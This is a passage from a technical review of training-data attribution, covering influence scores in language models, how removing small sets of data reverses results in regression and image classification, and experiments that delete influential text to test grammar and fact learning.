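Finding the answer in one of 500 documents is a lenient test of whether the model learned the fact from such documents. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that this kind of study does not clearly isolate the property it is meant to trace. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and identified the ten most influential sentences for each factual query. Only 19 percent of these sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as France and Paris, and another 66 percent mentioned just one. Much of the measured influence on a factual answer may therefore come from text about the same subject that never states the fact.

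For reasoning, the top documents more often demonstrated a method. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, appeared in the smaller model's top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope queries, and in the larger model's for all 20. Text from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was 50 times as common in the smaller model's top 50 for reasoning as in the pretraining data, and 62 times as common in the larger model's.

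A document can help with many problems if it shows a method for solving them. The researchers tested this by correlating the influence scores of all 5 million documents for each pair of queries. Two slope queries with different numbers but identical steps had a correlation of 0.89. Pairs of factual queries had almost no correlation, averaging 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger.

Formatting explains part of the agreement. Two slope queries with the same answer but differently arranged steps had a correlation of 0.55. As a stricter standard, the team used 0.30, the highest correlation between any of the larger model's slope queries and a query of another kind. Of the 190 pairs of slope queries, 138 exceeded it. Only 34 of the 190 pairs of linear-equation queries passed the same kind of test, and the researchers attribute most of the correlation in that task to superficial similarity.

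Concentration and diffuseness both describe influence on one query at a time, so neither measures how many queries a single page influences. One page of practice problems on the order of operations ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries. Its share of the influence on any single answer might be small, but it helps with many answers. The trivia page that ranked first for the tallest mountain query reached the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual queries.

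### Repetition, noise or missing documents

Factual recall does not have the steeper rankings, even though a fact can come from a single page. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model has to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over the many documents that repeat it. The repeated answers among the top 500 documents fit this explanation.

*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports a test that fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on questions and answers. The test compared the model's answers with the reference answers using BLEU, which measures matching wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.499 for a record with near-duplicates in the training data, 0.086 for a record included once and 0.062 for a record the model had never seen, so one exposure made little difference. Because the test concerns fine-tuning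 on short records, it does not measure how influence is distributed in pretraining.

Repetition explains the flatter factual rankings better than it explains the larger factual scores. Repetition alone should reduce each document's influence, as in the earlier example of ten copies. The scores could still be large if fewer documents contain the fact than contain a common mathematical procedure, but the experiments did not measure this.

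The steep reasoning slopes may also be partly noise. The steepest, −0.45, is for a query about the line through the points (41, 23) and (18, 92), and its most influential document is a web page about a lunar eclipse in 1946. No other query had a clearly unrelated document ranked first, but the team saw apparently irrelevant documents more often in the larger model's rankings and did not notice them in the smaller model's. Such documents sometimes have very large gradients, which can raise their scores for many unrelated queries. Researchers do not know whether these documents really influence the completions.

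Noise could help explain the difference between factual and slope queries, though Ruis and colleagues doubt this because it should affect both. If relevant documents have lower scores for reasoning, a spurious score of the same size is more likely to reach the top of a reasoning ranking and make it steeper. The average slopes of the rankings differ by only 0.02 to 0.04, so a few such documents could matter. The finding that influence is more concentrated for reasoning is therefore less secure than the finding that its scores per nat are lower.

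A more serious objection is that the sample may have missed the documents that matter most. If the model learned to reason from very rare texts, a random sample of 2.5 billion tokens might contain none of them. The low and stable scores for reasoning would then describe only the less important documents, and the model's reasoning would depend on a few specific sources rather than many.

The researchers consider this unlikely for three reasons. First, the influential documents they did find are relevant to the problems, and the sample contains answers to many of the steps, but these answers are not influential. Second, the scores correlate strongly between queries that need the same procedure. Third, the control queries, which look similar but require no reasoning, mostly do not show this correlation. They add that a model would hardly need to retrieve sums of small numbers from rare texts.

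Only the relevance of the top documents and the low rank of the step answers bear directly on the objection. The correlations and control queries show that the sampled documents carry information about procedures, but a rarer document with much greater influence could exist outside the sample. This is more plausible the rarer the text is. A sample of 1 percent of the corpus would have about a 37 percent chance of missing every copy of a text that occurs 100 times, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance for a text that occurs 1,000 times. A step such as 5 − 3 = 2 surely occurs far more often than that, so missing documents are a poor explanation for the arithmetic results. They are harder to rule out for an unusual worked example or a particularly clear explanation of slopes.

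### Influence without a query

All of these results depend on the choice of queries. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid that choice by asking how far each training example moves a model toward the parameters it has at the end of training. If θ_t stands for the parameters before a training step, θ* for the final parameters and Δ_t for the change made by the step, the contribution of that step is

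$$\lVert\theta^{*}-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta^{*}-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 \;=\; 2\,\Delta_t^{\top}(\theta^{*}-\theta_t)-\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$$

The left side is the reduction in squared distance to the final parameters. On the right, the first term is large when the step points toward those parameters, and the second penalizes the step's size. A step that points away from them contributes negatively. To divide a step among the sequences in its batch, the researchers assume that each sequence moves the parameters along its own gradient. They estimate the contributions from saved checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

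The result is a distance between sets of parameters, so it is not measured in nats and cannot show whether a sequence has a small effect on an answer. It also depends on which checkpoint is used as the endpoint. When the team replaced the final checkpoint with one from about a fifth of the way through training, the new scores correlated at about −0.55 with the original ones.

The measure and query-based scores rank different text highly. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, literature contributed relatively more early in training, while science and technology contributed relatively more later. When the researchers instead scored the training data by its effect on held-out text from a single subject, the highest-scoring sequences depended on the subject, and the shift from literature to science and technology did not consistently appear.

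Nishida and colleagues tested whether difficult text contributes more. They drew 1,000 sequences from each interval between checkpoints and used the finished 12-billion-parameter model to measure each sequence's perplexity, or how poorly the model predicts it. They then sorted the sequences into five equal groups by perplexity and rescaled the contributions within each interval to run from 0 to 1. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each group held about 20 percent of the rescaled total early and late in training. In the middle of training, the most difficult group's share rose to about 25 percent and the easiest group's fell to about 15 percent.

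Contributions can be split evenly between groups and still be extremely concentrated within them. Each group contains 200 sequences. If one sequence in each group made that group's entire contribution, five of the 1,000 sequences would account for everything, while each group could still have a 20 percent share. The rescaling can also make groups look more alike than they are. If 999 contributions lay between 0 and 1 and one was −100, the 999 would all fall between 0.99 and 1 after rescaling, and the groups would have nearly equal shares however much their original contributions differed. Group averages can therefore show whether difficult text contributes more than easy text, but not whether a few sequences dominate.

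## Small sets of data that reverse a result in regression and image classification

It is usually too expensive to retrain a large language model just to learn how some of its data affected it. But a regression takes less than a second to refit, and a small image classifier can train in 17 seconds. In both fields, researchers have found that removing the most influential data, less than 1 percent of the total, often reversed a result, even where each removed data point had almost no effect by itself.

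### One data point and a fixed share of them

In the simple case of an average of N numbers, removing one number changes the average by that number's distance from the average, divided by N − 1. One data point therefore moves the estimate by an amount of order 1/N, so in a dataset a hundred times larger, with numbers of the same kind, the change is about a hundred times smaller.

The standard error measures how much the average typically varies from one random sample to another. If the N numbers are independent and have a standard deviation of s, their sum has a standard deviation of s√N, so their average has a standard error of s/√N. The standard error also shrinks as the dataset grows, but more slowly than the effect of one point does.

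Now suppose we remove the largest 1 percent of the N numbers. Each of these N/100 numbers moves the average by about 1/N times its distance from the average. The N cancels when we add up these shifts, so the total shift is about one hundredth of the removed numbers' average distance from the original average, however large the dataset is.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, extend this argument to regression and many other statistical estimates. They use an influence function to calculate how far each data point moves the estimate. In a regression with one explanatory variable, a point is influential if its outcome lies far from the fitted line and its explanatory value lies far from the average. Adding up the largest influences in one direction gives the predicted shift:

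$$\text{shift} \approx \sigma\,T_{\alpha}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the influences, each multiplied by N. The factor T depends on the share of the data removed, α, and on the shape of the distribution. As N grows, σ and T usually settle at fixed values above zero, so the standard error shrinks to zero but the shift does not.

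If N = 10,000 and the influences, multiplied by N, follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the standard error is s/100. The top 1 percent of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so dropping those 100 points shifts the estimate by about 0.027s, or 2.7 standard errors. The largest of 10,000 normal values is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, so dropping that point alone shifts the estimate by only 0.04 standard errors. Dropping 100 random points would typically shift it by about 0.1 standard errors.

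| Data points | Standard error | Shift from the largest single point | Shift from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01s | 0.04 standard errors | 2.7 standard errors |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001s | 0.005 standard errors | 27 standard errors |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001s | 0.0006 standard errors | 270 standard errors |

Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if it lies about two standard errors from zero. In the dataset of 10,000 points, removing the 72 most influential would bring such an estimate to zero.

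A small share of the data can reverse a result even when influence is only mildly concentrated and has no heavy tail. In the example with normally distributed influences, the top 1 percent of points hold only about 7 percent of the total positive influence, less than the 12 to 52 percent that Grosse and colleagues measured in a language model.

If σ stays the same, a heavier tail reduces the shift. Broderick and colleagues simulated removing 1 percent of the data and found that T was 0.0266 for a normal distribution but 0.0022 for the Cauchy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite. In the Cauchy case, a few enormous values account for most of σ, and the other removed points add little. T is largest, at about 0.0995, when all the removed points have the same influence. Outliers still make results more fragile in practice because they increase σ, which also increases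 the standard error.

The argument also applies to a language model if the influences of its training sequences, multiplied by the number of sequences, keep roughly the same distribution as the corpus grows. A larger corpus then makes each sequence less influential without reducing the combined influence of the top 1 percent.

### Economic results that depend on a few observations

Trying every removal is impractical even for small datasets. With 400 observations there are more than a billion ways to leave out four, and at one second per regression the search would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead rank the observations by influence, remove them in that order until the summed influences predict a reversal, and refit the model once to check.

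One of their cases is a lottery that Oregon held in 2008 for places in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed winners and losers a year later and found that having Medicaid raised the probability that people rated their health as better than poor by 9.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

Dropping 155 people, or 0.66 percent of the sample, turned the estimated increase into a decrease of 0.3 points. Dropping 219 people, or 0.94 percent, produced a statistically significant decrease of 3.0 points. On average, each of the 155 people accounted for a shift of less than 0.07 points, or about 0.04 standard errors. The original estimate was more than five standard errors from zero, so the usual measure of uncertainty did not show that dropping so few people could reverse the result.

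In a trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) in Mexico, by contrast, removing one household out of 16,561 changed the estimated effect on household business profit from a loss of $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88, to a gain of $0.40. That household moved the estimate by about 0.84 standard errors, whereas the largest of 16,561 normally distributed influences would move it by about 0.03. Household profits have a heavy tail, so a single household can have this much influence.

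The original loss was too small to distinguish from zero, so the change of sign by itself is less striking. But removing 15 households, less than 0.1 percent of the sample, produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03. The two reversals alone do not show that one depended on many small influences and the other on a few large ones.

Other results are much harder to reverse. In a study of cash transfers to poor households in Mexico, reversing the estimated effect on household consumption in the last period studied required dropping 6.6 percent of the observations. That estimate was 7.6 standard errors from zero, not far above the Oregon figure of 5.5. But the share needed for a reversal depends on the size of the estimate relative to σ, not the standard error. By that measure, the cash-transfer effect was about twice as large as the Oregon effect (0.074 against 0.036).

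A reversal does not prove that a published finding is wrong. The researchers chose whom to drop after calculating each person's influence, and dropping people at random would almost never remove the same group. They recommend keeping fragile results but treating them as less likely to hold in slightly different populations.

The method also fails in some cases. In a model that combined seven microcredit trials, the summed influences predicted that dropping 0.5 percent of the data would lower one parameter from −3.10 to −4.97. Refitting without that data raised it to −1.60 instead. The parameter was the logarithm of a standard deviation already close to zero, where straight-line extrapolation is unreliable.

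### How few images flip a classifier's prediction

An image classifier has millions of parameters and no simple formula for its fitted values, so influence is harder to calculate than in a regression. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) measured it by training a very large number of networks on CIFAR-10. This dataset has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

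The researchers trained 300,000 networks, each on a different random half of the training images. For every test image, they recorded each network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means that the network classified the image correctly. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the margin from which training images were present:

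$$\text{predicted margin} = \theta_0 + \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{subset}} \theta_j$$

The weight θ_j is the amount that training image j adds to the margin when the network trains on it. Each test image has its own 50,000 weights, but the same 300,000 networks are used for all the test images. The team trained networks at a rate of 40,000 a day on a machine with eight processors, so training all 300,000 would take about a week.

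The researchers chose the weights by minimizing the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, so the resulting models are sparse, meaning that most of their weights are zero. The researchers used the penalty because they expected a prediction to depend on only some of the training images. The results support that choice, since a model fitted to all 300,000 networks without the penalty predicted new margins less accurately than one fitted to 10,000 networks with it.

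The penalty that makes the weights sparse also removes real effects that are too small to separate from training noise, so the remaining images may still have some influence. A very large number of such effects could add up.

The fitted models' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the margins of networks trained on new random halves of the data, after averaging out training noise. Ilyas and colleagues then used the weights to look for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify a given test image on average. They removed progressively more of the images with the largest weights, retraining each time, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. They added 20 percent to that number to be cautious.

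They did this for 300 randomly chosen test images. About half needed the removal of no more than 250 training images (0.5 percent of the training set) according to the main results, or fewer than 200 (0.4 percent) according to the paper's introduction. A fifth needed fewer than 40 (0.08 percent). For more than 90 percent of the 300 test images, retraining confirmed that removing the chosen images was enough.

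Removing images at random has a much weaker effect. Networks trained on a random half of the images, with 25,000 removed, still classified about 90 percent of test images correctly. The images with the largest positive weights usually look like the test image and belong to its class, which has only 5,000 training images. So 200 of them are 0.4 percent of the training set but can be up to 4 percent of the images from which the network learns that class.

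The number of training images needed to reverse a prediction also depends on how confident the networks were. The number can be small because a few training images have large weights or because the original margin was barely above zero. Near-copies probably explain some of the smallest sets, since for about 10 percent of test images, most of the annotators who checked them found a training image of the same scene.

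*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to language models, mainly ones with between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters. To avoid retraining, it learns small adjustments to a fixed model's internal activations that imitate the effects of different training subsets. It then solves for each example's influence with the same kind of penalty. The resulting estimates predicted the effects of training on different subsets better than the other methods tested, and influence was concentrated on a small fraction of the examples.

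That second result follows partly from the method. In the theory that Dagli and colleagues rely on, the number of subsets needed to identify k influential examples among n is proportional to k ln(n/k). With 11.4 million training examples, this expression is about 617 for 50 influential examples and about 70,000 for 10,000. The team used 1,000 subsets, which was too few to identify a pattern spread over thousands of examples, even if that was the true pattern.

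### When the group effect differs from the sum

The economic and image studies both score each data point's influence separately and select the points with the highest scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that this is convenient because researchers can calculate the scores once and reuse them for a group of any size. But the highest-scoring points are sure to form the most influential group only if a group's influence is the sum of its members' separate influences.

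If refitting the regression or retraining the network confirms a reversal, the reversal is real even if the individual influences don't add up. But when they don't, a different, smaller group might have been enough to reverse the result, so the 155 people in Oregon and the 200 images are upper limits on the number needed.

Even for a plain average, removing a group of numbers shifts the result by more than the sum of their separate influences. When we remove a share α of the numbers, each remaining one counts for more, so the actual shift is 1/(1 − α) times that sum. The difference is negligible when we remove 1 percent of the data, but the shift is twice the sum when we remove half.

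The gap can be much larger for duplicates, as in the earlier example of ten sequences that state the same fact. Each copy helps to hold the parameters in place, so removing all of them lets the parameters move much further. For simple classifiers such as logistic regression, Koh and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the removal of k identical copies:

$$\text{effect of removing } k \text{ copies} \;\approx\; \frac{k\,I}{1 - k\,h}$$

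Here, I is the influence estimate for removing one copy, and h is roughly the fraction of the loss's curvature that one copy supplies in its own direction. If we add k copies instead, the same calculation gives a denominator of 1 + kh and an effect of the opposite sign. The table shows the size of the effects for an invented case with h = 0.08.

| Copies removed or added | Sum of separate influences | Effect of removing them | Effect of adding them |
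|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × I | 1.09 × I | 0.93 × I |
| 5 | 5 × I | 8.3 × I | 3.6 × I |
| 10 | 10 × I | 50 × I | 5.6 × I |

Summing the individual influences understates the effect of removing ten copies by a factor of five and overstates the effect of adding ten by a factor of 1.8. Two groups with the same summed influence can also have very different effects if the rest of the training data contains many examples similar to one group and none similar to the other.

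In practice, the errors were regular enough for the sums to be useful. Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups of similar or influential training examples in each of five datasets. Each group contained between 0.25 and 25 percent of the data, and they retrained a logistic regression without each one. The rank correlation between the summed and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, though the sums were usually too small. On data constructed to break the pattern, the sum and a more accurate approximation could have opposite signs.

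There was one regular exception in the real data. When removing a group lowered the loss on a test example, the sum no longer consistently understated the change. The work of Heo and colleagues offers a reason. They add a term for each pair of examples in the group:

$$\text{change in loss after removal} \;\approx\; \sum_{i} a_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} b_{ij}$$

The number a_i is the usual influence estimate of how much the loss changes when example i is removed. The number b_ij is usually positive if examples i and j affect the loss in similar ways and negative if they affect it in opposite directions. When we add the examples instead of removing them, each a_i changes sign but each b_ij stays the same.

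Suppose ten identical examples each have a = 0.1 nats and every b is 0.01 nats. Removing them raises the loss by 1.5 nats when the pairwise term is included, compared with 1 nat when only the a values are summed. If the examples are harmful, with a = −0.1 nats, removing them lowers the loss by 0.5 nats, compared with 1 nat from the sum. For similar examples, the sum therefore understates the damage from removing helpful data and overstates the benefit from removing harmful data.

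Examples can also complement each other. Heo and colleagues prove that two similar inputs with different labels tend to have a negative b, so adding both helps more than the sum of their individual effects predicts. For example, a photograph of a cat and a similar photograph of a dog together help a classifier learn the boundary between the classes, while two similar photographs of cats mostly repeat the same information.

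Ignoring this redundancy can make the chosen examples worse than a random selection. The team selected 5 percent of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, the model answered 19 percent correctly after training on the examples that scored best individually, compared with 47 percent after training on a random selection. Including the pairwise term raised the result to 53 percent. *GRASP* (2026), also about choosing training data, similarly subtracts a penalty when the selected examples push the model in the same direction.

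Summed influences can also fail to rank groups correctly. Heo and colleagues compared these sums with retraining results for six combinations of datasets and models, including small neural networks, and chose groups of similar examples. The rank correlation was strong for handwritten digits but close to zero for the harder combinations. Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation by up to 0.67. The high correlations for logistic regression therefore do not reliably hold for neural networks.

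This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 results. When Ilyas and colleagues removed sets of between 10 and 1,280 images, the sum of each set's weights had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual change in margin. But their weights come from networks trained on different subsets, so each weight is an image's average effect when half of the other images are missing. An influence function measures a slope with the whole training set in place. The fitted weights therefore allow for some redundancy, which the slope cannot do. The removed sets also ranged from very helpful to harmful images, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

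Modelling every interaction directly is impractical because the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images form about 1.25 billion pairs and far more groups of three or more. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) looks for a compact description of the interactions. It proves that redundant and complementary groups can have such a description even when they produce interactions among many examples at once.

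A linear model can miss duplicates. For one test image, Ilyas and colleagues found that a set of near-duplicates had some of the largest weights when the networks were trained on random tenths of the data, but not when they were trained on random halves. Suppose the data contains ten copies of an image, and any one of them teaches the network what it needs. Each copy then matters only when the other nine are missing, which happens in about 39 percent of random tenths, only 0.2 percent of random halves, and never in the full training set. Each copy would have an influence close to zero, so a ranking by individual influence would place all ten low, although removing them together could reverse the prediction.

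## Retraining language models without the most influential text

An influence score is a prediction of how a training text affects a model. The most direct way to check it is to delete the highest-scoring texts, train a new model and see what changes. The test removes a whole group of texts at once because many small influences can add up, and it needs a control because training is noisy. Researchers have run it on small language models, for grammar rules and for facts.

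### Scoring sentences for a rule of grammar

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked which sentences help a language model learn a grammatical rule without containing the construction the rule applies to. They trained five models, each with about 67 million parameters, on the same 2.4 million sentences from the English Wikipedia, in the same order. Each model started from different random parameters.

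The test uses pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The dress crumples" and "The dresses crumples". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would get half of them right. The pairs cover 15 grammatical phenomena, including subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", and words such as "ever" that need a negation or a similar word before them.

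An influence function needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, and a right-or-wrong verdict does not. The researchers therefore traced this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{P(\text{grammatical})}{P(\text{grammatical}) + P(\text{ungrammatical})}$$

The fraction is the grammatical sentence's share of the pair's combined probability. The loss is 0.69 nats when the two sentences are equally probable, and it approaches zero as the model's preference for the grammatical one grows. Pairs with similar probabilities dominate the gradient. Other things being equal, a pair with equal probabilities contributes about 28 times as much to the gradient as one in which the grammatical sentence's log-probability is 4 nats higher.

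For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues ranked every training sentence by its estimated effect on this loss over several hundred pairs, and kept the other pairs for testing. They approximated the inverse Hessian with EK-FAC, as Grosse and colleagues had, and divided each score by the size of the sentence's gradient, so the scores are not in nats.

Next, they used hand-written filters to remove sentences containing the construction, which they call direct evidence. From the remaining sentences, they selected the 60,000 highest-ranked for deletion, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. Some filters are narrow. The one for agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun covers only nouns in the test, so it misses "It is not positioned to compete with those products", an ordinary example of the construction.

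### Deleting 60,000 sentences

The researchers then trained new models without the 60,000 sentences, keeping the same starting parameters and data order. As a control, they deleted 60,000 random sentences that had the same length and similar word frequency and also contained no direct evidence. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models for five of the phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Right / wrong form | Full corpus | Random sentences deleted | Influential sentences deleted | Extra drop |
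|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb | The dress / dresses crumples | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 3.2 points |
| "This" or "those" and noun | that grocery store / stores | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 8.6 points |
| Subject and verb across a relative clause | Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / suffers | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 12.3 points |
| "Ever" after "only" | Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% | 41.9 points |
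| Reflexive placed before its subject | It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 44.4 points |

Across the 15 phenomena, deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 44.4 points more than deleting random ones, with a median of about 12 points. Accuracy fell further with the influential deletion in all 75 comparisons (15 phenomena in five models). Random deletion alone changed the average accuracy by as much as 4.7 points, so a 3.2-point difference would mean little in a single model, but this one is an average over five models that all differed in the same direction.

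The damage was also specific to the phenomenon whose influential sentences were deleted. Compared with training on the full corpus, deleting a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, whereas deleting those of another phenomenon lowered it by a median of 0.3 points. The deleted sentences were therefore not just good training text in general. The largest effects on other phenomena occurred between closely related ones. For example, agreement of "this" or "those" with a noun was tested both with and without an adjective in between. The two versions share 38 percent of their influential sentences, and deleting either version's group lowered the score on the other by about 8 points.

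Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result. The researchers also deleted the 60,000 sentences that best matched the words in the test pairs, according to BM25, a keyword-ranking formula related to the TF-IDF search in the 2023 study. For 14 of the 15 phenomena, accuracy stayed within 5 points of the original. The influential sentences were closer to the construction in structure. One of those for c-command, which concerns the noun a reflexive refers back to, was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Unlike the test sentences, it has no relative clause between the noun and the reflexive, but the reflexive still has to agree with the right noun.

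In four of the larger drops, the models' scores fell from above 50 percent to below it. A model that had lost all knowledge of a rule should be guessing, and so score about 50 percent. At 6.3 percent, the models consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentence. This is likely because the deletion removed text that favours the grammatical form and left all the text that favours the ungrammatical one. If so, the large drop measures a shift in the balance between the two, and some of the text that taught the rule may still be in the corpus.

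Drops were larger for phenomena that the original models had learned poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between original accuracy and extra drop. Dai and colleagues infer that the models' performance on these phenomena depends on a small set of sentences or on fragile surface patterns. But accuracy measures only which sentence in a pair scores higher, not by how much, so the same modest change in scores reverses more pairs when the grammatical sentences lead by a small margin. The correlation could therefore appear even if the influential text contributed equally to every phenomenon. The drop for "only" is harder to explain this way, because accuracy fell from about 82 to 42 percent.

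### A small share and a large number

Sixty thousand sentences are a small share of this corpus, but they are many more texts than "a few sources" suggests. The same share of a corpus with 500 million sequences would be 12.5 million. To see how much the result depends on the number of sentences removed, Dai and colleagues repeated the test for two phenomena, removing only the 20,000 most influential sentences and using random deletions of the same size as the control.

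| Phenomenon | Sentences deleted | Extra drop in accuracy | Extra loss | Extra loss per 10,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This" or "those" and noun | 20,000 | 5.4 points | 0.130 nats | 0.065 nats |
| "This" or "those" and noun | 60,000 | 8.6 points | 0.217 nats | 0.036 nats |
| Subject and verb | 20,000 | 1.9 points | 0.041 nats | 0.021 nats |
| Subject and verb | 60,000 | 3.2 points | 0.102 nats | 0.017 nats |

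For noun agreement, the first third of the group accounts for 60 percent of the extra loss, so the higher-ranked sentences seem to matter more. For subject-verb agreement, the first third accounts for only 40 percent, not much above the 33 percent expected if every sentence mattered equally. Redundancy may distort both figures, because a lower-ranked sentence can matter more once the sentences above it are removed.

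On average, each of the 60,000 sentences accounts for about 0.000004 nats of the extra loss on nouns. This is a share of the group's effect, not the influence of a single sentence, but it gives an idea of how little each sentence needs to contribute for the group to matter. The researchers did not test whether removing only the top 100 or 1,000 sentences would have visibly harmed the model.

The top of the full ranking also differs from the deleted group. For sentences that begin with "there is" or "there are", 90 of the 100 most influential sentences contain the construction, compared with 15 percent of the top 60,000 and about 1 percent of the corpus. The filter took out all sentences with the construction before the deletion, so removing the top 60,000 without a filter might have done more damage for such phenomena.

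Direct evidence was not always so important, however. For the five phenomena with enough of it, the researchers deleted 60,000 randomly chosen sentences that contain the construction, and accuracy fell by 0.1 to 4.5 points. Deleting the influential sentences without the construction lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 34.5 points. The comparison is uneven because the researchers chose the first group at random and the second for its high scores. In one case, though, the random group included 87 percent of all the direct evidence in the corpus, and deleting it still lowered accuracy less than half as much as deleting the influential sentences.

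### Deleting every example that states a fact

Researchers who study facts can go further, because they often know which texts state a fact and can delete all of them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* with mT5-small, a pretrained model with 300 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1.56 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences, each with a blank for the model to fill in. They then chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. According to the dataset's annotations, 11,522 of the training examples state one of these facts, about 230 per fact.

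The researchers compared several ways of choosing which examples to delete. One followed the annotations, another used BM25, and three scored examples with gradients. Of these three, EK-FAC is the influence-function method that Dai and colleagues used, TRAK compresses the gradients before comparing them, and Grad-Dot multiplies the two gradients without using curvature. The researchers deleted the same number of examples with every method (2,000, 5,000 or 11,522), taking each fact's next-ranked example in turn until they reached that number. They then fine-tuned the model again from its pretrained state.

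The controls, which were fine-tuned again with nothing removed, answered 86 percent of the 50 facts correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 80 to 92 percent. The original model had answered all 50 correctly, so changing only the random seed lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points, more than some of the deletions did. The table gives the further drop below these controls. Yu and colleagues tested the gradient methods in their published form and with a modified loss that gives more weight to words the model already predicts confidently.

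| How the examples were chosen | 2,000 deleted | 5,000 deleted | 11,522 deleted | Fact-stating examples among the 11,522 | Drop on similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 4 points | 4 points | 9 points | 100% | 1 point |
| BM25 | 3 points | 5 points | 15 points | 76% | 2 points |
| EK-FAC, published | 13 points | 25 points | 30 points | 17% | 11 points |
| EK-FAC, changed loss | 18 points | 28 points | 44 points | 27% | 15 points |
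| TRAK, published | 9 points | 10 points | 8 points | 13% | 4 points |
| TRAK, changed loss | 13 points | 28 points | 40 points | 24% | 12 points |
| Grad-Dot, published | 3 points | 7 points | 7 points | 8% | 3 points |
| Grad-Dot, changed loss | 8 points | 22 points | 22 points | 17% | 8 points |

Deleting every annotated example lowered accuracy by only 9 points, with a standard error of 3. Deleting the examples selected by EK-FAC in its published form lowered it by 30 points, though these included only 17 percent of the examples that state the facts. Deleting the examples selected by TRAK or Grad-Dot lowered accuracy no more than deleting the annotated ones until the researchers changed the loss. Deleting examples by influence-type scores therefore doesn't always lower accuracy more than deleting the annotated ones, although it did for all three methods with the new loss.

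With every annotated example deleted, the model still got roughly 77 percent of the facts right. The pretrained model had answered these questions incorrectly, but it may have learned enough in pretraining for fine-tuning on other examples to bring out the right answers. Some of the remaining examples may also state a fact without being annotated for it, and others may make the answer easy to guess. All three would be forms of redundancy, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

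According to Yu and colleagues, the influential examples also mattered more because some of them teach the model the pattern of answers for a whole type of fact. For example, to answer many questions about where an orchestra or a film originated, the model has to learn that the answer is a country and which countries are likely. Deleting the examples that teach this harms many answers at once. The last column of the table supports this explanation, since deleting the examples selected by EK-FAC with the changed loss also caused a 15-point drop on other facts of the same types. Subtracting all 15 points from the method's 44-point drop still leaves 29, far more than the 9-point drop from deleting the annotated examples.

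The study has no control with random deletions. But no deletion changed accuracy on facts of other types by more than 4 points, so the drops do not come from a general loss of training data. The deletions were small, at 0.13, 0.32 and 0.74 percent of the data. The smallest removed 40 examples per fact, and with EK-FAC's published scores it lowered accuracy by 13 points. But an example deleted for one fact can affect others of the same type, so up to 2,000 deletions may have contributed to the loss of any one answer.

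### Text that raises the probability of a fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found the same gap between stating a fact and influencing its recall in a much larger model, though they did not retrain it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, they pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text. They then scored all 365 million passages in the corpus for each of 5,415 facts, so sampling could not cause them to miss an influential passage. Their scores are not in nats either.

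To check the scores, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They averaged this change over the ten highest-ranked passages for each fact.

| Text used for the extra step | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences that state the fact | +0.52 points |
| Wikipedia sentences ranked highest by BM25 | +0.41 points |
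| Wikipedia sentences ranked highest by influence | +0.90 points |
| Web passages ranked highest by BM25 | +0.83 points |
| Web passages ranked highest by influence | +2.11 points |

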